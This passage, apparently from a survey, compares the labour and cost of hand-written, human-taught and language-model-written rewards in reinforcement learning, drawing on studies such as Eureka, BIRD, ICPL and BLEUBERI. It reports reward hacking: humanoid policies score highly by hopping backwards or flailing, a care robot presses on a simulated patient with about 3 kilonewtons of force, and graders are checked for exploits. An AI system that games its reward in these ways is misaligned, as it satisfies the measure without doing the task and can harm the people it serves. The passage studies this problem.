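For language models, published figures usually give prices instead of hours. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, reports how long its labelling took. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair of answers, and together they completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. The work lasted about nine months, so the total at that rate would be roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs.

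*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the cost of a new project from the cost per sample of a 2022 project, which paid its crowdworkers at least $60,000. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) uses an older estimate of what annotated examples cost in general. For comparison, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports the cost of a simpler job, in which workers earned £9 an hour to label TikTok comments for hate speech.

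| What the money buys | Price of one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech label from a person | $0.083 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Comparison by a trained annotator | $0.10–0.70 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Annotated example from a person | $0.50–1.00 | *Balancing the Budget* |
| Preference sample from a crowdworker | $1.30–1.55 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Conversation and comparison, both by language models | $0.01–0.02 | Banerjee and colleagues |

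For small models, computing costs much less than labelling. *Balancing the Budget* reports that fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a processor rented for $1.75 an hour. At the prices in the table, paying people to annotate those examples would cost $5,000 to $10,000.

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and machine-made training data at equal spending. $1,000 buys 769 human samples or about 98,000 samples made by language models. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, using direct preference optimization, and had a language model judge the results. At every budget up to $1,000, machine-made data did at least as well as human data. At $13,000, human data overtook the best machine-made result in helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up in summarization.

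A small amount of human data could even make a model worse. Before any training, one model's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time. After training on 230 human comparisons, they won only 20% of the time. Getting back to 42% took about 6,000 comparisons, which cost $7,800.

A language model might favour answers from models trained on another language model's choices. To check for this, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons per task. They agreed with the judging model about as often as with each other, but the sample was small and neither researcher was independent of the study.

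*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives a reason to keep people involved. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to its starting data brought almost no improvement. Most of the gains came from the couple of per cent of the final data that people verified, which guided the automatic selection of the rest.

### Rubrics and graders

Writing rewards for language models by hand also takes labour. Rubrics for specialised subjects need experts, and a rubric often covers only one prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, calls the cost of expert writing prohibitive. Its examples include HealthBench, a test of medical conversations for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 dialogues. If each criterion took only two minutes, writing them all would have taken about 1,600 hours of physicians' time.

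Someone also has to check the criteria. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, 71 experts reviewed 32,274 criteria for 1,051 candidate tasks. They made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, about one for every eight criteria. The final benchmark includes 406 of the tasks.

The price of such work is often hard to see. The six experts who wrote rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026), a system trained on travel planning and research tasks, were colleagues who did it as part of their jobs, without extra pay. A language model can write the rubrics instead, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), but that model worked from reference answers, which also have to be produced.

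Expert rubrics may be worth the labour of writing them. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that training on about 1,000 expert-written examples, with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt, raised a model's score on a separate instruction-following test by 8.4 percentage points. It also cites a finding that human-written rubrics were about 27 points more accurate than model-written ones when the same model did the grading.

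Verifiable rewards are cheap to run but expensive to build. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that sell training tasks. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, such as a set of software tests. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a few complex ones cost $20,000. Some also need a simulated website or application, which costs $20,000 to $300,000. One simulation can serve hundreds of tasks, and according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, laboratories reuse them for later models.

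A task at $1,000 costs as much as 769 human comparisons at $1.30, but the two prices are not directly comparable. Fitting a reward model takes thousands of comparisons, while one grader can score any number of attempts at its task. The $1,000 also covers the instruction, which a learned reward would need too. Part of the money does go toward making sure the reward is sound. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader for reward hacking.

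For these tasks, computing can cost more than the human labour. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of $2,400 of computing per task from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. Mechanize assumes 64 attempts at a task, with 500,000 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, at $15 per million tokens. One round of attempts would therefore cost $480, and $2,400 would pay for five. If the estimate is right, saving $500 on a task isn't worthwhile if it wastes the computing. However, Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

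### Work that the comparisons leave out

Most of the measurements come from people who developed the method that did better. They knew how to use it and had reason to choose tasks that suited it. No outside team has repeated the Crusher or backflip timings. The measurements also omit several kinds of work.

Teaching time leaves out the work of building the features and the software through which teachers give their answers. In one of OpenAI's tasks, for example, the researchers had to add thick white lines to the picture because people could not judge depth without them. Teaching time also leaves out the time spent checking the result. Crusher's comparison trials covered 150 km at about 3.3 metres per second, which is more than 12 hours of driving and probably longer than the demonstrations took.

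Timings for hand design can also be too low, because they usually end when the designer is satisfied, even if the reward is wrong. More than half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment submitted a reward that did not encode the task, and correcting it would have added to their timings. Learned rewards can need repairs too, which take more of the teachers' time.

### When learning pays for itself

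Suppose it takes S hours to set up a learning system. Writing a reward by hand takes h hours, teaching one takes t hours, and checking a learned reward takes c hours more than checking a written one. Learning breaks even after n rewards, where

$$n = \frac{S}{h - t - c}$$

The table below sets c to zero. The first set-up time, 500 hours, is about three months' work for one engineer who builds the system from scratch. The second, 8 hours, is for an engineer who adapts existing software. Both are assumptions, as are the exact figures of 300 and 3 hours for Crusher's sensors and 12 and 1.5 hours for its overhead maps.

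| Case | By hand | Teaching | Rewards needed if S = 500 | Rewards needed if S = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crusher, onboard sensors | 300 hours | 3 hours | 2 | 1 |
| Crusher, overhead map for a test | 12 hours | 1.5 hours | 48 | 1 |
| Crusher, timed trial | 1 hour | 0.2 hours | 625 | 10 |
| Backflip | 2 hours | 1 hour | 500 | 8 |

A team that builds its own system to learn a single reward will rarely save labour, unless the reward is as hard to write as the one for Crusher's sensors. With existing software, learning can save labour after a few rewards. But if each learned reward takes an extra hour to check, the last two cases never break even. Learning also saves little when tasks are as simple as those in Rani and colleagues' study, where untrained people wrote a reward in minutes.

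Wages can change the result. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and a teacher costs $12, about the £9 paid to the people who labelled TikTok comments. Writing the backflip reward then costs $200. Teaching it costs $12 plus $100 for an extra hour of checking by the engineer, so each learned reward saves $88. The eight hours of set-up cost $800, so learning breaks even at the tenth trick, even though it saves no hours. If the teacher must be a specialist who also costs $100 an hour, the two methods cost the same per trick and the set-up cost is never recovered.

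## What changes when a language model writes the reward?

In OpenAI's backflip test, teaching the trick by comparisons took less time than writing a reward by hand. Xie, Zhao and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a description of the same trick and a summary of the simulator's variables (*Text2Reward*, 2023). GPT-4 wrote a reward function as a short program, and a simulated one-legged robot trained on it succeeded in 100 out of 100 attempts, by the researchers' own count.

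GPT-4's training data may have included OpenAI's backflip formula, which had been online since 2017. But the method also worked on less famous tasks. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, policies trained on GPT-4's rewards did about as well as, or better than, policies trained on expert-tuned rewards. If such code takes only a few minutes of someone's time, saving labour is no longer much of a reason to learn a reward from people. That depends on whether the code is good and how much work it takes to check.

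### Propose, train, score, revise

A model's first attempt is often flawed, so most systems have it revise the code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set out the loop that many later systems follow:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed, and writes 16 reward programs.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each program.
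3. A task metric scores the policies, and the software keeps the program whose policy scored highest.
4. GPT-4 receives that program, along with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

The record helps because a score alone doesn't show which term to change. Without the record, the average normalised score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks, each with a reward written by the researchers who designed the task. Eureka's rewards did at least as well on 24 of them (83%), with an average normalised gain of 52%. But Eureka could try 400 programs per task (five rounds of 16, with the whole search repeated five times), and it chose among them using the metric that later decided the comparison. The task designers presumably tried far fewer. The training settings, however, had been tuned for the human-written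 rewards.

When Eureka's search began from a human-written reward, the resulting reward beat both the human's and the one Eureka wrote from scratch. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. The mistakes that specialists made in Booth and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation.

Later systems changed parts of the loop. While Eureka keeps only the best program from each round, *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) keeps a population of programs and has GPT-4 combine parts of two good ones. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that needs no task metric. Instead, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, judges pictures of the robot's attempts.

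### Which parts of the loop help

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that puts 14 published methods into a single program so that researchers can swap their parts. The paper compares six of the methods on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every method but one trained 40 policies per search.

An automated version of REvolve, with no human judges, did best on every group of tasks except the simulated humanoid tasks in HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest.

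The researchers also tested 30 design choices by adding each to the methods it suited, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training where it earned the most reward, instead of the final one
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking programs by whether the policy completed the task
- showing the language model its last four exchanges.

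With 30 choices, about one would probably look clearly helpful by chance even if none had any effect. Still, simple choices helped a lot. After trying 24 configurations based on RDA, the researchers had two new methods, which came first and second overall.

Further rounds of revision did not bring the generated rewards closer to human-written ones. The researchers measured this with a distance that is 0 when two rewards lead to the same best policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, the distance stayed at around 0.2 to 0.3. Over five rounds, it fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in 10. Smaller distances were not associated with higher scores.

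The loop replaces an engineer's trial and error with computation. On HumanoidBench, one search averaged about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

### High scores for strange behaviour

Most of these methods need a score to choose between programs. On Meta-World, the score was a check for success. On the other tasks, the methods that used a score ranked programs by return under the benchmark's hand-written reward. So someone had already written a reward for each of those tasks, and the search could exploit any fault in it.

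To see whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the paper's authors watched 257 video clips and rated how fully each policy completed its task. For most clips, they also rated whether it did so in the way they expected. They didn't know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the study's purpose. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

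| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: robot arms | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo: simple moving robots | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax: care for a patient | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench: walking and crawling | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two weak correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark did because the arm reached the patient and looked right. They were probably wrong, since the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. On HumanoidBench, people gave lower ratings because the benchmark rewards moving forward while upright, even if nobody would call the movement walking.

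Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned a high reward, defined as more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed their limbs. The researchers then wrote two simple scripts, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much. So the problem lies in the hand-written reward, and a better search would only find more ways to exploit it.

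One Assistax policy learned to scratch a simulated patient's itch and scored well on the reference reward. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but they evidently didn't prevent this.

On the clips they both rated, the raters agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). A study with two raters, both authors, can't settle what counts as natural scratching, though few people would dispute clearer cases, such as that hopping backwards is a poor way to walk.

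### Scoring from pictures

RDA tries to catch such behaviour by checking how the robot does the task. It splits the instruction into steps, and a vision-language model gives each step a score from 0 to 1 with a reason. RDA keeps the program with the highest average score and uses the reasons to revise both the steps and the code.

In one task, a humanoid had to stand behind a box, keep contact with it and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the box. With an early RDA reward, it leaned on the box with its torso, which also got the box to the target. The judge noted that the hands were barely touching the box, so the model multiplied the reward for moving the box by the amount of contact from whichever hand was touching it less. The robot then earned nothing for pushing unless both hands were on the box.

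Lee and colleagues report how well behaviour matched the instructions on four such humanoid tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. RDA scored 0.70, Eureka 0.47 and the hand-written rewards 0.25. RDA completed the tasks slightly less often than Eureka. The ratings came from another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, so they would not reveal a mistake that both models tend to make.

In the BIRD study, a vision-language judge was about as close to the benchmark as human raters were on low-scoring policies, but on high-scoring ones its average error was about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for people. A search that relies on this judge may therefore stop improving once its policies are fairly good. The judge also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the result, which the researchers discovered only by watching the clips.

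A judge can easily see that a button is down, but it can't see a force of 3 kilonewtons. Giving it the simulator's measurements along with the pictures should help, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends this.

### When success is rare

A score also gives little guidance when early policies almost never succeed. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines this problem in small grid worlds where an agent may have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote shaping rewards, then revised them up to three times after short training runs. The table shows average success rates over ten runs.

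| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Hand-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, large grid | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| Corridor with locked door | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| Gap in a line of lava | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| Four rooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

The 58% is an average of runs that mostly either worked or failed badly. In one failure, the reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. The paper calls this reward flooding, and people make the same mistake with one-sided bonuses. The other common failure was getting details of the simulator wrong, such as the number for an action.

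Revision seems to have fixed the failures on the first two tasks, but the instructions for revising also included a list of common mistakes. The researchers therefore ran a fairer test, giving the models the same list and a full description of the simulator before the first attempt. Haiku's first attempts then succeeded 79% of the time on the key-and-door task and 52% in the corridor. Across three language models and two tasks, no gain from revision was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Much of the original improvement may therefore have come from people writing better instructions.

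Automatic checks can also do harm. One check warned of reward hacking whenever a policy earned a high reward but rarely succeeded. The researchers also used the check on robot running and hopping tasks, which have no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero. The warning appeared in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

### People choose and the model rewrites

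In other systems, people judge the behaviour and the language model only writes the code. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) has GPT-4 write six reward programs per round, trains a policy on each, and shows a person a video of each policy. The person picks the best and the worst, and GPT-4 uses these choices to write the next six programs.

Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the other five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing the overall winner takes four more, for a total of 49.

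Yu and colleagues compared their method, ICPL, with PEBBLE and two other methods that fit a reward model to comparisons. Software answered the questions. All the methods did equally well on the two easiest of the nine tasks. On the other seven, ICPL scored higher with 49 answers than any other method did with 15,000. The researchers estimated that ICPL reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of at least 30.

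Most of this saving seems to come from GPT-4's prior training. In a control experiment, it wrote 30 programs with no feedback, and the best of them beat all three rival methods on all seven tasks. Picking the best of 30 takes 29 comparisons, so someone still has to judge the results. Feedback between rounds also helped, raising the score for a four-legged robot from 9.4 to 12.0.

Real people gave less consistent answers than the software. With five volunteers on five tasks, ICPL did about as well as in the simulated tests or slightly worse, and by the researchers' count it beat the control on three tasks. The researchers also tried a task with no obvious metric, making a humanoid jump like a person. Most programs made the robot hop by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. In the first round, the volunteer chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground,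 which a metric based on height would have rejected. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs before jumping. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred this jump to the best one made without feedback.

Having a language model write the reward does not always reduce the number of questions people are asked. In the human-feedback version of REvolve, ten people each compared 20 pairs of videos in each of seven generations, or 1,400 pairs. That is more than OpenAI used to teach a backflip, and the clips were far longer, at 30 to 40 seconds each. For a simulated car, new judges gave the resulting policy an Elo rating of 1575, close to an expert human driver's 1586. A policy trained on an expert-written reward got 1397. REvolve with an automatic score in place of people reached 1529, so most of its advantage over the expert's reward did not depend on the 1,400 judgements. Hazra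 and colleagues tested REvolve against hand-written rewards and Eureka, so their results don't show whether it needs fewer human comparisons than fitting a reward model does.

A sentence can carry more information than a choice between two videos. Text2Reward lets people describe what went wrong, such as that a robot told to lie down is lying the wrong way up. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%. The improvement was smaller when GPT-4's first program was poor. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves, but they used only the videos and learning curves that an ordinary user would see.

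### Checking code against demonstrations

A language model could also look for a reward program that explains demonstrations supplied by people. This would be inverse reinforcement learning with readable code in place of fitted weights. None of the 14 methods in BIRD works this way, but some use trajectories to test a program before devoting computing time to it. CARD, for example, checks whether a new reward gives successful trajectories from earlier rounds a higher return than failed ones.

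While developing its methods, BIRD tried a check based on demonstrations. A program passed if it gave more reward to an expert's trajectories than to those of a policy that moved at random. The check rejected none of about 600 programs. Removing it made no difference to the average score in one pair of otherwise identical set-ups. In another pair, the average score was 0.12 lower without the check, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether removing it caused the drop.

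The check was probably too easy, because a reward that favours flailing over walking can still rank walking above random twitching. A harder test, closer to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, would train a policy on each program and reject the program if that policy received more reward than the expert while behaving worse. This would catch the flailing humanoid, but someone would have to judge which behaviour was worse.

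### The work that remains

With a language model, writing a reward for the backflip takes a few minutes, far less time than teaching it by comparisons. Learning the reward therefore takes more labour than writing it, however many tricks the robot has to learn. The advantage is less clear for a vehicle like Crusher, because Eureka trains dozens of policies in a simulator, and a team without an accurate simulation of the terrain would have to test its candidate rewards outdoors.

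People still have to describe the task, explain the simulator's variables and provide a score or a judge. These steps can go wrong. BIRD, for example, reports that some of its task descriptions were inaccurate. Someone then has to watch what the robot does, because it may get a high score by hopping backwards.

People who watch two policies and say which is better are doing the same work as a teacher in preference learning. A language model can remove most of this work when software can recognise success, such as whether a button has been pressed. It removes much less when success depends on how a robot moves or how hard it presses on a patient. People judging those tasks may need force readings as well as video.

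## Can a learned reward specify what nobody can write down?

The hand-written reward in the BIRD study gave a high score to a humanoid robot hopping backwards, which anyone watching could see wasn't walking. People who favour learned rewards often cite cases like this. If teachers can convey aims that engineers can't put into a formula, learning rewards would be worthwhile even if engineers' time cost nothing.

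The argument could mean that people recognise good behaviour they can't define, that more numbers can be set from data than by hand, or that a learned reward can express aims that no written reward can. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

### Recognising a good summary

Researchers have long scored summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts how many of the words and phrases in a reference summary also appear in the new one. A summary can share most of those words and still be hard to read. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries, and people preferred summaries optimised for this model to summaries optimised for ROUGE.

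*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that the study left out newer metrics, which compare meaning instead of wording. Training on those had already produced less garbled text than training on word overlap, so the learned reward beat a formula with known faults. But many of the newer metrics are models fitted to data, so including them would not have tested a better hand-written reward. A learned reward doesn't guarantee a good summary either. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), the language model at first earned high rewards for empty lines and random characters.

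A formula much like ROUGE later did surprisingly well. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is usually

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{brevity penalty} \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where p₁ is the share of the answer's words that also occur in a reference answer, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on. The brevity penalty lowers the score of an answer that is shorter than the reference. At 80% of the reference's length, for example, it multiplies the score by 0.78.

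*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU on 889 prompts for which users had compared two chatbots' answers. With five reference answers written by other language models, BLEU matched the users' preferences 74.2% of the time. Two strong reward models matched them 76.7% and 77.6% of the time, and always picking the longer answer matched them 65.1% of the time. Training with BLEU as the reward raised one model's average score on four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, while training with a reward model raised it to 45.9. Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%.

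This shows that training can succeed without a reward model, but nobody had written down what makes an answer good. BLEU only measures resemblance to the references, so it depends heavily on their quality. With references from a small, weak language model, its agreement with users fell to 60.9%, which is worse than picking the longer answer. Human judgement still entered the reward through the example answers used as references in training, which came from people and from language models such as ChatGPT, itself trained on human feedback.

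### How much of a preference fits into words

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how well written criteria can predict people's choices. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had already judged through ordinary activity, such as upvoting a story, accepting a paper or merging a code change. The texts cover 42 tasks in seven fields.

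For each task, the researchers built three predictors. The first used only short programs, such as a check that a software change doesn't break any tests. The second added written criteria, such as that a proof has no gaps, which a language model applied to each text. The third, the full model, also read the text itself and learned directly from people's verdicts. The score is the chance that a predictor ranks a text people favoured above one they didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

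For upvotes on Reddit stories, programs and criteria together scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured is therefore

$$\frac{0.665-0.5}{0.792-0.5} \approx 0.57$$

Some of the full model's lead came from cues unrelated to the quality of the writing. Even after correcting for these, the researchers estimate that the criteria miss at least 34% of the preference. Across whole fields, criteria and programs captured at least 85% in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Preferences about jokes were easier to put into words than the researchers had expected, with about 85% captured for upvotes on Reddit.

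What the criteria miss can change which text is chosen. The researchers used each predictor to select a favourite from groups of texts, such as several answers to one question. The table covers cases where the two selections differed and people had chosen one of them.

| What people decided | People chose the full model's favourite | People chose the criteria's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Which papers get many citations | 81% | 19% |
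| Which papers a conference accepts | 68% | 32% |
| Which stories get upvotes | 60% | 40% |
| Which mathematics answer the asker accepts | 58% | 42% |
| Which papers a conference highlights | 57% | 43% |

To test whether a longer or better-worded list of criteria would close the gap, the researchers kept searching until new criteria added almost nothing, and estimated how much the undiscovered ones could add. They also estimated that a perfect judge would raise the criteria's score by at most 0.031. Still, the result depends on how well a language model can apply a criterion written as a phrase. When two people read texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did, they often mentioned clear writing, a twist or a new idea. A rubric can include "the idea should be new", but applying it requires knowing what readers have already seen. Training on thousands of earlier stories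 gives a model some of that information.

Gehrmann found a similar gap on a narrower question, whether a summary's content comes from the article it summarises. He gave language models the same written instructions that human annotators had received. The best model's answers correlated at 0.50 with the annotators' answers, compared with 0.59 for a model trained on such annotations. But he warns that the trained model may have learned quirks of the annotation process.

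### When written criteria do better

Predicting preferences well doesn't guarantee a good training reward, and Spangher and colleagues did no reinforcement learning. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared the two kinds of reward in training. A language model wrote a checklist of weighted yes-or-no questions for each request, and a judge model and small programs graded the answers. On FollowBench, which tests whether answers meet every stated constraint, training with checklists raised a model's score from 71.4% to 75.3%, while training with a leading reward model lowered it to 69.5%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the reward model raised the score from 33.5% to 44.8%, and checklists raised it only to 36.2%. This makes sense because a request with explicit constraints already contains most of the criteria for grading the answer.

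*Beyond Correctness* (2025) seems to contradict Spangher and colleagues. It tested reward models on pairs of creative texts that did not differ in grammar, factual accuracy or length. Standard reward models picked the text people preferred only 52.7% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing got 81.8% right. So fitting a reward to comparisons doesn't guarantee that it will recognise good writing. Spangher and colleagues trained each full model on the kind of judgements it had to predict, whereas general reward models probably learn mostly from other kinds of text.

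The labels may also have favoured reasoning in words, because the evaluators applied written criteria, which a reader giving an upvote need not do. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses part of this test, the 11 professional evaluators spent eight hours learning to apply a rubric. They then scored each text for creativity, style and emotional resonance.

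### Personal styles of driving

Engineers can write rewards for driving style, even though a passenger may know that a car's driving feels wrong without being able to explain why. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses separate terms for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency, and users set the weights. The aggressiveness term rewards hard acceleration and quick turning. *Drive My Way* (2026) instead converts a user's instruction into reward settings, which experts review before training.

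With adjustable weights, passengers don't need to define a relaxed ride. They can change the settings until they recognise a ride they like. A learning algorithm can also do the adjusting. *STAGE* (2026) uses preference learning to place a driver's style on a single scale, and the user then chooses a point on it. But to save labour, its designers wrote rules for comparing pairs of driving examples, so much of what the system learns about style comes from those rules.

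*Driving Like Yourself* (2026) fits a reward model to each user's own driving and reports that the learned styles closely match the recorded ones. But users may not want a car that drives as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) found that people tend to want a car that drives less aggressively than they do, and that they prefer the style they wrongly think is their own.

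Asking people to compare behaviours avoids this problem. Palan and colleagues taught a robot arm to reach for things the way each person wanted, using about 30 minutes of that person's time. The comparisons let the algorithm set weights that participants could not have stated themselves, but only for features the researchers had listed, in a formula the researchers had written.

### More numbers than anyone could set

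The largest test of learned route preferences is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. It measures accuracy by how often the recommended route exactly matches the one a driver took. Worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9% of car trips. Adding hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and a learned reward raised it to 49.6%.

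The researchers compared simpler and more complex rewards in nine metropolitan areas to see where the improvement came from. The learned rewards in the table all use the same algorithm.

| Reward | Car routes matched | Moped and scooter routes matched |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-set penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned linear reward | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Learned neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
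| Learned weight for each link in the road network | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network and link weights together | 50.3% | 55.6% |

For cars, the total improvement over hand-set penalties is 7.6 percentage points. The learned linear reward, the closest in form to the hand-set one, accounts for 2.8 points, and the other 4.8 came from using a larger function.

Even the first third may not come entirely from better weights. The researchers received the hand-set reward as a finished formula without seeing all the features behind it, so the two rewards may have used different information. The learned rewards also started from the penalties the engineers had set by hand. The choice of algorithm mattered too. A linear reward learned with LEARCH, the method used for Crusher, matched 42.4% of car routes, slightly fewer than the hand-set penalties did.

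The large reward has about 360 million weights worldwide. An engineer who spent one second on each would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years, and would not know what numbers to choose. The algorithm chose them using 110 million recorded trips. At this scale, learning from data can clearly specify a reward that a person can't write by hand. With Crusher's far smaller data set, the learned costs were only slightly better than the engineers' costs.

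However, many of the largest weights don't describe what drivers value. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. The usual penalty for private roads sent drivers on a long detour, and the algorithm learned a large positive weight for that stretch that cancelled the penalty. In Spokane, it learned a large negative weight for a road that the map wrongly showed as open to cars. An engineer could have corrected the map and left the reward alone, but would first have had to find the errors. Unlike simpler rewards, these weights also can't help with new roads, because each applies to only one link.

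An algorithm can also match the routes drivers took without finding the routes they prefer. The trips came from people using navigation, so many of them probably followed a suggested route. The researchers acknowledge that some of what their algorithm learned does not reflect people's true preferences.

### Aims that no reward of the usual kind can express

Google's engineers could not have found 360 million good weights by hand, but they could have typed them in if someone had supplied the list. Likewise, any trained reward model is a program and a set of numbers, and in principle a person could have written both. So a handwritten reward can express any aim that a learned reward of the same form can.

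Some tasks can't be specified by either a learned or a handwritten reward. The standard rewards in reinforcement learning, called Markov rewards, depend only on the present situation, the action and the situation that follows. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no Markov reward, whether the designer describes the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories.

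Suppose the robot in the field has to pass two bushes and can go left or right of each. Its owner wants it to go left of one and right of the other, so that both sides of the robot get scratched equally. The robot's state records only which bush it has reached. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for going left and right at the first bush, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards at the second.

| Route | Acceptable to the owner? | Return |
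|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | Yes | L₁ + R₂ |
| Right, then left | Yes | R₁ + L₂ |
| Left, then left | No | L₁ + L₂ |
| Right, then right | No | R₁ + R₂ |

R₂ must be larger than L₂ for "left, then right" to beat "left, then left", but L₂ must be larger than R₂ for "right, then left" to beat "right, then right". No numbers satisfy both conditions, and discounting the second reward doesn't help. Even if the owner compared a thousand pairs of routes, the algorithm couldn't find a suitable Markov reward, because none exists.

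Abel and colleagues give a similar example with two states, and another that sounds even simpler, in which the agent must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also generated random tasks in tiny worlds, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, no Markov reward could express some tasks, and such tasks became more common as the acceptable policies differed more. Their algorithm takes a list of acceptable policies and either finds a Markov reward or reports that there is none.

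Giving the reward more information solves this problem. If the robot's state also records which side it took at the first bush, an engineer can give it 1 point for taking the other side at the second. A learning algorithm could find that reward too. Reward models for language models rarely have this problem within a single answer, because they score the whole answer at once. A test suite does the same for a finished program.

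### Whose preferences the reward contains

Even when a reward can express the aim, teachers' judgements are only a proxy for it, and the choice of which judgements to use affects what the reward favours. For academic papers, Spangher and colleagues found only moderate agreement (a rank correlation of 0.47) between the criteria that predict citations and those that predict prizes. A reward model for good research would therefore favour different papers depending on whether its makers trained it on citations or prizes.

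Teachers also disagree with each other. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models on everyday questions without a single right answer. Their scores ranged from 59.0% to 84.1% on a test of correctness, but only from 60.0% to 68.7% on the everyday questions. The paper attributes this ceiling to disagreement among people, who split roughly 70 to 30 on such questions.

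Suppose 70 of 100 teachers prefer short answers and 30 prefer long ones. A reward model fitted to all their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula gives short answers an advantage of

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The fitted reward would give short answers exactly the same advantage if all 100 teachers mildly preferred them and picked them 70% of the time, so it does not distinguish disagreement among teachers from a mild preference they all share.

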